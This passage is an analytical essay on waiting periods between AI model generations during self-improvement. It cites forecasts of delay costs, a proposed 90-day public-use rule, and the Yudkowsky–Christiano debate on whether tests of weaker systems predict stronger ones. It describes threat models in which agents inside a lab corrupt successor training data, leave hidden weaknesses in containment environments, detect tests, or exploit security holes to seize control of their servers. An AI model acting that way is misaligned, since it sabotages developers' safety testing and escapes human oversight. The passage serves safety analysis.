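Forecasters have estimated this effect for a rule that would keep every new model out of AI research for a fixed period. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days, because research continues with the best model already in use. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's own estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI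 research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

These estimates come from the same group's modeling, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. If the forecasts are roughly right, waiting two or three months for evidence after each step would delay the loop by months rather than years, so the waiting could be compatible with fast self-improvement.

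Under this argument, a laboratory could still choose not to wait. Patel expects leading laboratories to release fewer of their best models, because preparing a public release slows down their internal research. He therefore wants a rule that no model may help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days, partly so that developers can learn from its problems and improve its alignment. His rule amends Amodei's proposal for a wait that would slow the loop (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Like the sceptic, Patel thinks developers should learn from deployment between steps, but he doesn't expect them to do so without a rule.

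### Options that appear only with greater capability

Most of these replies concern capability, where a mistake usually costs time and the developer can correct it. They offer less protection against an agent that does something harmful:

- A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but it doesn't show what the agent did on the company's network while looking for the proof.
- Improvement on every task covers safety only if the score counts every serious harm.
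- A simulation helps only if the agent behaves in it as it would in the real world, which is doubtful if the agent can tell the two apart.
- Fast retesting may find a harm only after it has happened.

An agent working inside a laboratory could even increase the danger. According to Patel, the most dangerous place to deploy an untrustworthy model is the data center where an AI system builds its successor. Agents there could corrupt the training data of later models or leave hidden weaknesses in the environments meant to contain those models. That would also be a self-induced shift, and it could damage the developer's later safety tests.

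Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more broadly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers can test their methods only on AI systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on systems strong enough to do so. A much more capable system has options that weaker ones lacked, so good behavior in the tests may not carry over. If it doesn't, people may get no second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

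The old data contain no examples of the choice that matters. Suppose an agent can't find security holes in the computers it uses. It completes 10,000 tasks without exploiting one, but this doesn't show what it would do if it found one. The next version receives the same kinds of task and finds a hole in 1% of them. Reweighting the old results can't help, because the old agent never had the choice in any of them. Even 10,000 tasks with the new version would provide only about 100 relevant cases. If it exploited none of those holes, it could still have a true rate of exploiting as many as 3% of the holes it finds (with 95% confidence).

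In 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument. He agreed that developers may have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. If capability grows gradually, weaker systems should show many of the same problems while people can still correct them. He also expected AI systems to speed up research considerably before any of them could overpower humanity.

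Gradual growth makes the security example easier to handle. Developers can plant a fake security hole in a test environment and see what the agent does, long before it could find a dangerous one by itself. They can repeat the test with each version and watch for a trend. This works for options people have thought of, provided the agent doesn't recognize the test.

The disagreement is partly about whether an agent's behavior with minor options predicts its behavior with major ones. An agent might leave a small security hole alone because exploiting it would gain nothing and people would probably notice. Neither reason would apply to an option that gave it lasting control over its own servers. Christiano's reply convincingly rebuts the claim that early tests teach nothing, but it doesn't show that the lessons will still hold once a failure is irreversible.

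Gradual growth also has to be slow enough for people to notice the problems. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum period of safety testing before a company uses a new model internally. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because more capable models can have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that arise in large groups of agents, over long tasks or through an agent's memory. If safety tests need to become longer while each generation takes less time to develop, waiting will delay self-improvement by more than the forecasts for a fixed testing period suggest.
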